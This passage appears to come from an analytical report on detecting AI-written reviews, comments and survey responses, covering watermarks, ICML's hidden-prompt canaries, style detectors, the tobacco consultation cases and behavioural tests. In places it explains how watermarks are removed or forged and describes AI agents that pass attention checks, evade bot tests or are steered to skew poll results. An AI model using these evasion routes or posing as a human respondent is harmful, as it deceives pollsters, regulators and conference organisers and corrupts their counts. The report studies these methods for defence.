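But a signed record is attached to a file, and most contributions are not files. When someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a review form, the form receives only the text, so the collector has nothing to verify, even if the paragraph came from a signed document. A watermark survives copying because it is in the words themselves.

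Signed records could still be useful where collectors accept attachments, such as photographs in product reviews or documents sent in as public comments, but only if the collectors preserve the records. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images* lists uploading, downloading, editing, converting and sharing among the steps that can strip the metadata. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a person made the file. The record can also go out of date. Nemecek and colleagues note that after an edit, a file's signed metadata may contradict the watermark in its text.

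Neither method works for a tick, a star rating, a vote or an order. An agent may write several paragraphs of watermarked reasoning before giving a kettle five stars, but the shop receives only the number 5. The developer couldn't sensibly watermark the number itself, because watermarks rely on choices that make no difference to the reader, and changing the number would change the rating.

### Removal, forgery and unmarked models

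Rewriting weakens a watermark because it replaces the words that carry it. According to the Korean news report *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입* (정, 2026), OpenAI's own tests on 400-token texts found that detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. Someone who thoroughly edits an AI draft might weaken a watermark this much without meaning to hide anything. In the research that Nemecek and colleagues review, watermarks largely survive light edits, but paraphrasing by a second model weakens them a lot, and they don't survive translation.

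OpenAI had earlier treated this as a reason to wait. In 2024 it confirmed that it had built a text watermark but not released it. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reported that the company considered the detector "trivial" to bypass and worried about its effect on non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing.

A watermark is *strong* if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the text significantly worse. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two main assumptions: the attacker can judge whether one version of a text is as good as another, and can produce altered versions that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality.

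The proof works because a prompt usually has a huge number of good answers. Only a tiny fraction of them can carry the mark, or the detector would constantly flag unmarked text. An attacker who can keep moving from one good answer to another will therefore almost certainly reach an unmarked one, even without the key. The researchers also removed the marks of three existing text schemes, including the green-list method, with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, which seems right, because models are good at judging and rewriting text.

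The theorem rules out a guarantee against determined attackers, but it doesn't imply that most people will try to remove a watermark. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, accept the result and propose regulating detectors without claiming that they work against everything. A provider would obtain a certificate before release, issue signed reports from its detector, and recalibrate the detector once it is in use. This is sensible for a regulator who wants to know how well a detector handles ordinary text, but less useful to a collector facing a bot farm, whose operator has money at stake and may change methods after every failure. A watermark is more likely to catch someone like the Miami store manager than such an operator, so a count of marked contributions will tend to overstate delegation and polishing relative to fabrication.

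Forgery produces the opposite error, a mark on text the model didn't write. In the green-list scheme, anyone with the detector's key could work out which tokens are green and choose words to match, which is one reason for companies to keep their keys private. Researchers have also studied "watermark stealing", in which outsiders learn enough about a mark from a model's output to imitate it. Someone could use forged marks to make a campaign group's genuine letters look automated. Nemecek and colleagues mention schemes that let anyone verify a mark with a public key without being able to forge it, so keeping detectors private is partly a design choice.

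Forging or removing a watermark takes some effort, but using an unmarked model takes almost none. The software that runs a model applies the watermark while choosing each token, so anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Developers can avoid this problem by training some marks into a model's weights, but they can't make every open-weight developer do it. If a collector finds no mark, the text may come from a person, an unmarked model, a marked model whose detector the collector can't use, or a marked model after heavy editing. If a pollster reports that 3% of written answers carried a watermark, that figure, adjusted for false positives, gives a rough minimum for AI involvement but no maximum.

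### Marks planted by the collector

Collectors who send contributors material to read before responding can hide instructions in it that are visible to a model but not to a person. One of the survey studies described earlier did this with white text. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) did it on a much larger scale in 2026, to find peer reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to.

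ICML's *LLM Policy* describes two rules for reviewers. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing, apart from inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers, and Policy B permitted limited uses. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' account (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), says that reviewers stated a preference and that nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

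The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair was below one in ten billion, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by accident. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden instruction. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review written under Policy A.

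This error rate is far lower than any of the detection methods above could offer for a short text, because the collector controls the test. ICML chose phrases that were unlikely to appear by chance, whereas a watermark detector has to add up many slight biases in word choice. The method also needs no help from AI companies and can work on models without watermarks.

The hidden instructions exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews showed AI use. Many of the 506 were "reciprocal reviewers", who review because they have submitted papers. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their 398 designated reciprocal reviewers had broken the rule.

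The 1% figure is a minimum. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, so the method would have missed some reviewers who did nothing to avoid it. It would also have missed anyone who rewrote the model's text or found the instructions. Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method is easy to circumvent and was publicly known for almost the whole review period. They think it may have caught only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and copied the output.

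They also say they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions, so a flagged review might have been accurate and useful. Enforcement caused problems for other people too. Some papers lost reviews and needed new reviewers, some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, and the organisers expected some reviewers whose own papers they had rejected to stop responding.

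Other researchers object to the practice itself. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes a researcher named Atito, who found a hidden prompt in the copy of her own paper that another conference, NeurIPS, had prepared for reviewers. She called such prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved and blames reviewers too much. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defended them as "viable and feasible". These positions are compatible because a method can reliably prove that someone broke a rule but do little to improve reviews.

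Pollsters could copy the design by hiding instructions in a questionnaire, and agencies by hiding them in the text of a proposed regulation. The method would work even without written answers if the instruction told an AI agent to tick a particular sequence of boxes. With five options per question, a person answering at random would match a sequence of five about once in 3,000 attempts. But a blind respondent's screen reader might read the hidden text aloud, so the pollster would need to check that the text didn't reach people. Shops have less opportunity to hide instructions, because people can review a product without reading anything the shop has written. The method may also stop working as models improve, because criminals use hidden instructions to hijack AI agents, which gives developers good reason to train their models to ignore such instructions.

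## Recognising AI text by its style and estimating its share

Most collectors can't test for the watermarks that AI companies use, and most text reaches them without a signed record. They can still use a *style detector*, a classifier that uses only the text to predict whether an AI wrote it, or which AI did. It doesn't need a watermark or help from the company that runs the model. But it relies on writing patterns that may also appear in human writing and that change from one model to the next.

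### How a detector works

To train a detector, a developer collects text that people almost certainly wrote, usually from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and has language models write about the same subjects. A neural network then learns to give the AI texts high scores and the human texts low ones. The developer also picks the score above which the detector flags a text. This cutoff is usually high, because a false accusation tends to do more harm than a missed AI text.

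Some detectors skip this training and measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Models mostly choose words to which other models also assign a high probability, so very predictable text looks like AI output, even when it is conventional academic prose written by a person.

AI detectors differ in what they report. GPTZero, a popular commercial tool, estimates the probability that a text is human, AI-written (including human text rewritten by AI) or mixed, and reports the most likely category with a confidence level. Its competitor Pangram can also split a long document into segments and report the share that look AI-written. A plagiarism checker can point to the copied source, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that AI detectors offer no such evidence that readers can check.

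General-purpose models can now recognise AI text about as well as specialised detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models one document at a time and asked who wrote it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by humans. Pangram's detector also identified 97% and flagged none of the human texts. (One of the researchers works for Pangram.) GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, was right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The documents averaged 751 words, though, much longer than most reviews or survey answers.

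The researchers also asked the models who had come up with the ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source correctly about 97% of the time in a sample of 860 documents. If that held for public comments, an agency could separate many comments with human ideas and AI prose from those where an agent supplied both, which a watermark can't do. A two-line kettle review probably contains too few ideas to judge.

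### Which model wrote it

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, showed that models write in recognisable ways. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. A classifier trained on 10,000 responses per model identified the source of the rest with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for telling apart four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, at 59.8% compared with 25% for guessing.

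Much of the difference is in word choice. A classifier still got 88.9% right after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "such as", and Claude often used "according to" and "based on". Accuracy stayed above 91% when another model paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese, but fell to 58% when it summarised them. For each of these tests, however, the researchers trained a new classifier on text rewritten in the same way. A collector wouldn't know how a contributor had rewritten a review, so it should expect worse results.

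The classifier also had to pick a name from a fixed list, even for a model that wasn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's responses to ChatGPT.

Classifiers can also become less accurate when a model is updated. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Sun's type of classifier on one version each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, using texts of 90 to 220 words, including product reviews. It identified the right family for 99.6% of new texts from those versions. Accuracy fell to 72% for later versions, and to 65% when the kind of text changed too. The researchers' own method, which learns how each family writes and picks the one most likely to have produced the text, scored 84% and 74% on the same two tests.

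Frontier models can identify which company's model wrote a text, even without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues showed them stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, the best model, Fable 5.2, was right only 35% of the time. Identifying the exact version was nearly impossible, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

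The three strongest models wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's allegations that the Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's output. A disclosure based on style could therefore report "mostly Claude" for comments that Kimi wrote. A collector with access to Anthropic's watermark detector could check the longer comments for Claude's mark.

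Frontier models can also identify people from their writing. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, none of which had been public. This works mainly for people who have published a lot online, but an agency that runs anonymous comments through such a model to look for AI text may also be able to identify some of the commenters.

### Verdicts on single comments

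Suppose an agency receives 10,000 comments and AI wrote 5% of them. The agency's detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 450 of the 500 AI comments and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. The detector classifies more than 98% of the comments correctly, but people wrote about one in six of those it flags (95 of 545), and the agency would discard these if it deleted every flagged comment.

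At the error rates that Desai and colleagues measured for the best detectors, the agency would get 485 correct flags and about one false one, which almost eliminates this problem. That result depends heavily on whether those rates hold for the agency's own comments.

One worry is that detectors mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English-test essays by Chinese students. Newer commercial tools seem much better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost nothing from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and they found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants.

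*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company, which employs one of the researchers. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections by a human editor raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The detector with the lowest rate, Binoculars, did poorly at telling AI text from human text in Ko and colleagues' tests. It may have few false positives because it rarely labels any text as AI-written.

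Human text polished by AI is a bigger problem, even for good detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a test on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After an AI lightly refined them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the definition of AI text. Desai and colleagues count human text as AI prose if a model has edited it at all, while Pangram tries to set a minimum amount of editing.

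Suppose that 1,000 of the agency's 9,500 human commenters had used AI to tidy their wording. If Pangram flagged their comments at the same rate as the abstracts, it would flag 640 of them, more than the 485 flagged comments that AI wrote by itself. Most of the flagged comments would then express people's own views, even though the detector hardly ever flagged human writing done without AI.

Anyone who wants to escape detection has a good chance of doing so. The same paper found that detectors missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been further processed to look human. Most detectors also have a recommended minimum text length, such as the 300 words that the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin suggests.

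### Estimating the share in a whole collection

The agency can't tell which 95 of its flags are wrong, but it knows roughly how many to expect. That is enough to estimate the total. If *p* is the true AI share, and specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate, then:

flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

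In the example, the detector flagged 5.45% of the comments. The correction gives (0.0545 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0445 / 0.89, which is 5%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

The weak point is that the agency has to know the error rates. If the real false positive rate is 3%, the detector flags 735 comments. The agency, still assuming 1%, estimates an AI share of about 7%. The table shows how much wrong assumptions matter when AI comments are rare and when they are common:

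| Real error rates (the agency assumes 90% sensitivity and 1% false positives) | Estimate if AI wrote 5% | Estimate if AI wrote 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| False positive rate is 3% | 7.1% | 51.1% |
| Sensitivity is 70% | 3.9% | 38.8% |

The main worry is the false positive rate when AI text is rare and sensitivity when it is common. More data doesn't reduce either problem. With 10,000 comments, chance alone moves the estimate by only about half a percentage point in either direction.

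The agency can measure the detector's false positive rate by running it on similar comments from before ChatGPT, although people's writing may have changed since. It needs many such comments. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and found no errors, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would also make no errors on 200 texts about one time in 20. If the agency assumed the rate was zero when it was really 1.5%, it would estimate the AI share at 6.6% instead of 5%.

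Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the agency would have to generate its own AI comments and hope they resemble those actually submitted. If a campaign disguised all 500 AI comments well enough to cut the detector's sensitivity to 4%, the estimated AI share would be about 0.2%.

### Estimating from word frequencies

A collector can also estimate the AI share without judging any individual text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the vocabulary of a whole collection with that of known human and AI writing. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 1.4% of a new collection's sentences, AI probably wrote about 10% of the sentences in that collection, because 1.4% is a tenth of the way from 1% to 5%.

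One word would be unreliable, so the full method uses many:

1. The researchers count how often each word appears in human texts from before ChatGPT.
2. They have a model write similar texts and count again. For consumer complaints, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025), the model first compressed a real complaint into a more concise form and then expanded it.
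3. For each sentence *x* in the new collection, they calculate its probability under the human word frequencies, *P*(*x*), and under the AI ones, *Q*(*x*).
4. They choose the AI share α that makes the whole collection most probable, which means maximising the sum of log((1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*)) over all the sentences.

The calculation for "crucial" is the prevalence correction again. It treats the word as a very poor detector, with 5% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, and has the same weakness. If people pick up the word from chatbots and start using it in 1.2% of their own sentences, the estimate rises from 10% to 14.5% with no change in AI writing.

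Liang and colleagues tested the method on known mixtures of AI-written complaints and complaints that predate ChatGPT. It overestimated the AI share every time, giving 1.8% when the true share was zero, 7.3% when it was 5% and 26.5% when it was 25%. An error of about two percentage points is small when a quarter of the collection is AI-written, but it makes the method a poor way to tell 1% from 3%.

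They then applied it to 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 537,413 corporate press releases. By August 2024, the estimate for complaints was 17.7%, though the validation results suggest the true figure was nearer 16%. The estimate for press releases on one platform, Newswire, peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and was 23.8% in September 2024. The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound, since the method can miss AI text that people have edited heavily.

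These estimates are shares of sentences, not documents, so 18% could mean that AI wrote 18% of the complaints from start to finish, or that nearly everyone used it for a sentence or two. That difference matters for a tally of complaints. The method is better at showing trends and comparing groups. For example, it gave 19.9% for areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% for areas with more, though differences in how people write could account for part of that gap.

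### Other estimates, and who made them

The most prominent count of AI-written reviews is *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), which analysed reviews of academic papers for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, and did the analysis after a researcher publicly offered a bounty for it. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

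False positives are unlikely to explain much of the 21%. Emi ran the same detector on the conference's 2022 reviews, and it didn't class any of them as fully AI-generated. The figure for "some involvement" is less certain because it depends on the detector's threshold for light editing.

Emi also found that reviews with more AI text gave higher scores. He argues that reviewers must be leaving the judgement to AI as well as the wording, since polishing alone wouldn't change the scores. That is plausible, but less careful reviewers might be both more lenient and more inclined to use AI.

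ICLR's organisers were more cautious. They ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told the senior academics overseeing each paper only about reviews that both had flagged as entirely AI-written. Those academics treated the flag as one sign of a low-quality review. The organisers called the accuracy of detectors "far from perfect" and didn't want to punish reviewers whose judgements were sound. Requiring two flags reduces false positives, although perhaps not by much if the same unusual texts confuse both detectors. Having someone read the review probably protects reviewers more.

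Isley and colleagues found that 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was primarily AI-written, although the programme prohibited it. GPTZero gave them free access but didn't make the estimate. The main results don't share a unit:

| Material | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints (Liang and colleagues) | August 2024 | Word frequencies | 17.7% of sentences |
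| Newswire press releases (Liang and colleagues) | September 2024 | Word frequencies | 23.8% of sentences |
| ICLR 2026 peer reviews (Emi, for the detector's seller) | November 2025 | Pangram | 21% of reviews fully AI-written |
| Master's applications (Isley and colleagues) | 2025 cycle | GPTZero | 56% of applicants with at least one AI-written essay |

Estimates with methods this clear are hard to find for product reviews. Most reviews are too short to judge one by one, but the word-frequency method doesn't need long texts, and a large shopping site has millions of reviews from before ChatGPT for comparison. Such a site could make a reasonable estimate of how much of its written reviews is AI text without accusing any customer.

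### The EU tobacco consultation

In 2026, the European Commission asked the public about revising its rules on tobacco products and advertising. It received more than 80,000 responses, whereas 97% of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. Two Dutch news organisations, NOS and Pointer, ran more than 65,000 of the responses, from 15 countries, through the AI-text detector Pangram. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation with AI* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that Pangram classed 35% of them as almost certainly written entirely by AI, and 71% of the 786 Dutch responses. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) put the overall share at about 30%.

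The journalists linked most of the AI-written Dutch responses to a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Posters in tobacco shops carried a QR code that led to a short questionnaire. The tool turned the answers into a first-person text, which the user could send to the Commission.

Philip Morris objected that users had "full control" because they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. It denied steering users and accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens whose views they disliked. In the statements that Torbidoni and DutchNews quote, the company defends the use of AI and doesn't dispute the detector's figures.

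Detector error is unlikely to explain the result, since even a 3% false positive rate would account for only about two of the 35 percentage points. The exact figures are less certain, because the responses came in many languages and the strongest evidence for Pangram's accuracy is on English. Desai and colleagues left non-English text out of their false positive tests because they suspected some of it was machine-translated. Dutch or Portuguese respondents here could also have used translation tools.

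The word "flooded" could mislead, though. If 35% of the 65,000 responses were AI-written, more than 42,000 were not, which is still an unusually large number. Some of those may have come from organised campaigns too, but Pangram couldn't show that.

Pangram also could not link a response to Philip Morris, because text from a company's tool that runs on a commercial model will closely resemble the text that model produces for other users. Synhaeve (2026) states in *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s.*, a motion in the Dutch parliament, that British American Tobacco used a similar tool. Tracing the responses to a company therefore required other evidence, such as the tool's set arguments. NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's AI tool* (2026) reports that nine in ten Dutch-language responses seemed to come from the Philip Morris system. That is more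 than the 71% that Pangram classed as fully AI-written, so the tracing apparently didn't depend on Pangram's classifications alone.

The evidence for the campaign itself is better. DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded the company for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising. The ruling confirms that the campaign took place, but doesn't establish whether the responses reflected people's opinions.

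A style detector can't settle the main disagreement, which is whether these responses were fake. DutchNews called them that, but a smoker who scans a poster, answers some questions and presses send is a real person who may well oppose the rules. Such a response is closer to delegation than to fabrication. But the tool seems to have done more than improve the wording. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), only one of the 11 concerns that users could choose from supported stricter rules. In at least 50 cases, the tool added arguments against regulation that the user hadn't selected. The committee campaigns on one side of the dispute, but it was summarising the journalists' findings.

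If those findings are right, the responses may be decent evidence that many customers opposed the rules but poor evidence of why. Supporters of the rules who scanned the same poster would have had little to choose from, so the responses also can't show how smokers' opinions divide, let alone the public's.

The evidence was much weaker in an earlier dispute. In 2025, a separate EU consultation on tobacco taxes drew 18,480 responses, and critics alleged an industry campaign partly because thousands used phrases such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, an opinion piece in The Critic, replied that these are ordinary phrases. It cited an analysis by Clearing The Air, a website about harm reduction, which found each phrase in fewer than 1,500 responses and very little repeated text. The first point is a good one, since opponents of the tax would naturally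 use these phrases. The lack of repeated text is evidence against a copy-and-paste campaign, but it is weaker evidence against an AI-written one, because a language model can easily write thousands of differently worded letters making the same argument.

For the 2026 consultation, the most useful evidence would be the tool's records of what each user selected, what the AI wrote and what the user changed before sending. If Philip Morris kept such records, it could use them to support its claim that users were in control.

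## Recognising AI contributors by how they behave

Watermarks and style detectors need text, so they don't work on star ratings or ticked boxes. A collector that runs its own website can still record how a person or program filled in the form. *Behavioural fingerprinting* recognises automated contributors from patterns in how they act, so it can work on a survey made up entirely of ticked boxes.

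### What a collector can observe

A web page can log the time of every click, keystroke and paste. The collector's server receives the IP address that each response comes from, and the browser sends details of the device, such as its screen size and language. If contributors have accounts, the collector also knows what they did before and can look for accounts that share a device or a bank account.

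| Observation | What suggests automation | How a person might produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A long survey finished in seconds | Clicking through without reading |
| Typing | Text that appears all at once or at a very even pace | Dictation, or pasting from notes |
| Pointer | No movement between clicks | Using a phone or a screen reader |
| Order of pages | Answers to questions that the form never displayed | A fault in the form or the browser |
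| Network address | Hundreds of responses from one address | An office or university with a shared connection |
| Device | Many respondents with identical browser settings | Owning a popular phone |
| Account history | Surveys completed at all hours, every day | Several relatives using one account |
| Links between accounts | Many accounts paid through one bank account | A couple with joint finances |

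Some of the innocent explanations are common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Some of them probably copied the question into a chatbot and pasted its answer back, but copying the question into a translation tool leaves the same trace, and in both cases a person was taking the survey.

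Often no single company has all this information. Many pollsters buy responses from a *panel*, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. The panel company knows how many surveys each person took last week and how many quality checks they failed. But if the survey runs on another company's software, the panel company can't see how the person typed or moved the pointer.

### Turning observations into a score

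A few observations are almost enough on their own to show that a form was not filled in by hand. For example, if a form shows question 9 only to people who answered yes to question 8, nobody filling it in by hand can answer question 9 and leave question 8 blank.

Most observations only change the odds that a contributor is an AI. Suppose that 5% of a survey's respondents are agents, so the odds that any one of them is an agent are 1 to 19. In test runs, 30% of agents and 5% of people finished in under two minutes, so a fast finish multiplies the odds by six. If 40% of agents and 10% of people never moved the pointer, not moving it multiplies the odds by another four. A respondent who finished fast and never moved the pointer has odds of 24 to 19, or a 56% chance, of being an agent. If 50% of agents and 2% of people share a network address with 20 others, the chance rises to 97% for a respondent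 who also does so.

Multiplying like this is correct only if the observations are independent, and often they aren't. Someone on a phone has no pointer to move and may also answer faster. The second observation partly repeats the first, so the score exaggerates the evidence against phone users.

A simpler rule is to flag anyone who fails at least one of several tests. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tried 12 tests on 211 people in person and on a range of AI agents. Only five were useful: a typing test, two hidden instructions, a task that is easy for AI but nearly impossible for people, and a version of reCAPTCHA that scores visitors in the background. The researchers dropped the other seven, including one on how respondents used a slider, because either nearly all the agents passed or more than 16% of the people failed.

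The typing test was the best. It looks for unusually fast or even typing, too few keystrokes, and pasting that doesn't fit human habits. Adding the other four caught more online respondents, but also some of the people tested in person:

| Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Qualtrics panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
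| Mechanical Turk | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Three commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with a person helping | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests | 0.0% | 0.0% (four tests only) |

The designer of the agent in the last row could practise on the survey itself. Six other experts designed agents without seeing the tests, and all six agents failed them. The tests therefore depend heavily on secrecy, so collectors have a reason not to publish their methods.

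### The UK vaping consultation

In October 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care asked the public about a plan to ban tobacco sales to anyone born in 2009 or later, and about restrictions on vapes. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. According to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), the department "unambiguously" identified 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of automated programs and analysed only the remaining 27,921.

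The department gave two grounds. First, the data in these responses didn't fit the path people took through the form when completing it by hand. Second, the responses often repeated one another and arrived at a high rate from a few network addresses. The first ground is much stronger evidence than a high suspicion score because, if the department applied the rule correctly, it should have flagged very few people who used the form normally.

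Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath published a study of the case in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using the government's reports and a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes their findings in detail. None of the flagged responses contained free text, although the form had 27 boxes for it. All but two answered only three questions. More than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, and just as many listed social media as how the respondent had heard about the consultation.

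Counting these responses would have reversed the result. Among valid responses to the question, 79.6% supported restrictions on disposable vapes and 18% opposed them. Maani and Gilmore calculated that 81.3% would have appeared opposed if the department had treated every response as genuine. The formula for shifted totals gives nearly the same figure, 80.7%, if 76.5% of responses all oppose the restrictions, along with 18% of the remaining 23.5%. The gap probably arises because some genuine respondents skipped the question.

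The government's report is a fairly good composition disclosure, since it states how many responses the department excluded and roughly why. But its opening summary mentions only "nearly 28,000 responses", so someone who read no further wouldn't learn that the department had excluded more than three times as many.

Outsiders can't verify the classification, because DHSC hasn't disclosed its specific detection methods. It refused the researchers' first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It refused a narrower request because it considered the metadata and demographic data exempt under sections 24 and 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which cover national security and law enforcement. It eventually released only the content of the flagged responses.

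That content does support the department's view. Nearly 91,000 people filling in a long form would be very unlikely to answer just three questions each and agree almost unanimously. However, it doesn't settle whether there were people behind any of the responses. Suppose a campaign website let supporters press a button, then submitted three fixed answers for each of them from its own server. DHSC would have seen much the same pattern, even though each response represented someone. The published evidence doesn't show whether this happened. Campaigns have dominated a UK tobacco consultation before, accounting for 665,989 of the 668,433 responses on plain cigarette packaging.

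The study established only that the vaping responses were automated, but the Guardian, IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* (2026) and Bowthorpe's *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026) attributed them to AI. The University of Bath's press release, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), uses "bot" and "automated" and doesn't mention AI. A simple script can submit three fixed answers without a language model, so this case doesn't prove that 76% of a consultation came from AI.

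DHSC told the Guardian that its controls "worked effectively in this case". That seems right, but the campaign was crude. A less uniform one would be harder to notice, and as Maani pointed out, we don't know about the campaigns we can't catch.

### An AI respondent that passed the usual checks

Pollsters have long relied on *attention checks*, such as a question that tells respondents to pick a particular option to show they read it. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattentive people, not opponents that adapt.

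*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested attention checks on an AI respondent. The respondent ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best, and was given a new invented demographic profile for each trial, including age, income and education. The whole analysis covered 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions. The AI respondent took 20 attention checks 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

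It was also easy to steer. It chose the Republican 38.3% of the time when asked about the 2028 presidential election. An instruction to favour one party moved that figure to 97.3% or 1%, depending on the party, while the party affiliations it reported hardly changed. A pollster who checked only whether the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans wouldn't have noticed the change.

Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many added responses would change who was ahead. It would have taken 10 to 52, depending on the poll, and 55 to 97 to move the new result outside the margin of error. These numbers reflect the closeness of the race more than the use of AI, since the same number of people lying would have had the same effect.

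Nobody added responses to a real poll. An attacker would need accounts with the panel company, and the company would have to select those accounts for the poll. Westwood thinks polls that recruit people by random telephone number or postal address are probably immune.

The 99.8% figure is strong evidence that attention checks no longer separate people from AI, but it is much weaker evidence about behavioural tests, because in the main trials the software generated answers without operating a survey page. Westwood separately demonstrated the AI respondent entering answers on real survey pages, and concluded that anyone relying on user behaviour is "fighting a losing battle".

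Later results are less bleak. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* extended Westwood's instructions to prepare agents for the kinds of test it used, and still caught every agent that worked without human help. The one agent it never caught, which had human help, took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for a person. That agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, whereas Westwood had estimated about five cents per survey.

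At $6.23 per run, nobody would use such an agent to earn survey payments. But a campaign that wanted to change a poll's result could run it 52 times for about $324, if it had the accounts and knew the tests. High running costs therefore protect surveys from petty fraud better than from political manipulation.

### How many agents take surveys

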